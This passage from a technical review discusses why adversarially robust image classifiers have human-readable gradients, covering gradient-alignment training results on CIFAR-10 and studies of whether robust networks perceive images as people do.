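The explanations of Srinivas and colleagues and of Ilyas and colleagues can both be true of different parts of the gradient, although they seem to conflict. Off-manifold sensitivity is useless because a pattern that never varies among real images cannot help to classify them, yet the relabelling experiment showed that imperceptible patterns are useful. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe may come from directions off the manifold, and the predictive patterns from faint variation along it. An autoencoder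 compresses images and probably loses this faint variation, so Srinivas and colleagues may have counted some useful patterns as off-manifold noise.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the manifold explanation as a reason to use robust networks when searching for realistic changes to an image that would alter its classification.

### Training for readable gradients

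Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks on unaltered images but added a term to the loss that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t))]

Here the sum runs over the classes t, and g(x, t) is the direction in which the image x should change to look more like class t. The simplest choices for g point from x to an arbitrary photograph of the class or to the class average. A more principled choice uses a diffusion model to estimate the gradients of log p(x | t) and log p(x), then subtracts the second from the first. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the gradient an ideal classifier would have for log p(t | x).

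The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The last column is accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Towards one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
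| ResNet-18 | Towards class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Towards diffusion-model gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% |
| ViT | Standard | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| ViT | Towards one photograph per class | 78.1% | 15.5% |
| ViT | Towards diffusion-model gradients | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| ViT | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.8% | 43.0% |

Raising λ made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. Adding the new term to existing adversarial training methods also raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. This is strong evidence that shaping the gradient can make a network more robust.

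It is less clear that readability itself makes the network robust. Etmann and colleagues warned that training for alignment could improve robustness just by shrinking the gradient. Ganz and colleagues' loss uses a cosine, which ignores the gradient's length, so it does not directly reward shrinking, but the gradients may still have shrunk as a side effect. Their targets are also consistent from image to image, and that alone might make a network more robust. A good control would be to train towards class averages with their pixels shuffled in one fixed order, which would be equally consistent but unreadable.

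The single-photograph result also suggests caution in interpreting readable gradients. The gradients of a network trained this way point towards one arbitrary frog because its trainers chose that frog. They still describe the network correctly, but their resemblance to a frog is not independent evidence that the network recognises frogs as people do.

### Whether robust networks see as people do

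Adversarial training makes faint patterns too risky to use, so the network needs other evidence to classify photographs, and much of that evidence is large and visible. Using it is enough to make the gradient readable, even if the network ignores some of what people respond to or combines the visible features in a way no person would.

Robustness can also make a network ignore too much. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe images in which a change with a small ℓ2 norm clearly alters what a person sees, but a network robust to all changes of that size must keep the same label. They also noted in 2020 that claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualisations, and called for careful experiments with human subjects.

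Measurements so far mostly support the more modest interpretation. In the experiments described earlier, people learned more from synthetic images of a robust network's units than from images of a standard network's units, but robust classifiers often disagreed with people about unusual images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by repeatedly starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 90%. They then used the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², to estimate how many dimensions the images occupy, where the λⱼ are the variances along the images' main directions of variation. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and n if it is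 spread equally over n directions.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks had far more than the photographs. The synthesised images showed signs of matching human perception only for the few classes with the fewest dimensions.

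The method itself partly produces the link between robustness and dimension. A tiny change to noise is enough to make a standard network confidently classify it as a cat, so the resulting samples keep nearly all the variation of the original noise. For a robust network, gradient ascent has to change the image much more, which removes some of that variation. The remaining gap is harder to attribute to the method, because these networks do confidently classify a vast range of images that people would not recognise.

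None of these experiments tests the gradient directly. Researchers could do so by changing photographs by equal amounts, either along a robust network's gradient or in other directions that look equally natural, and asking people which change makes the object look more like a given class. If people and the network ranked the changes in the same order, that would be better evidence of shared perception than a gradient that resembles the object.
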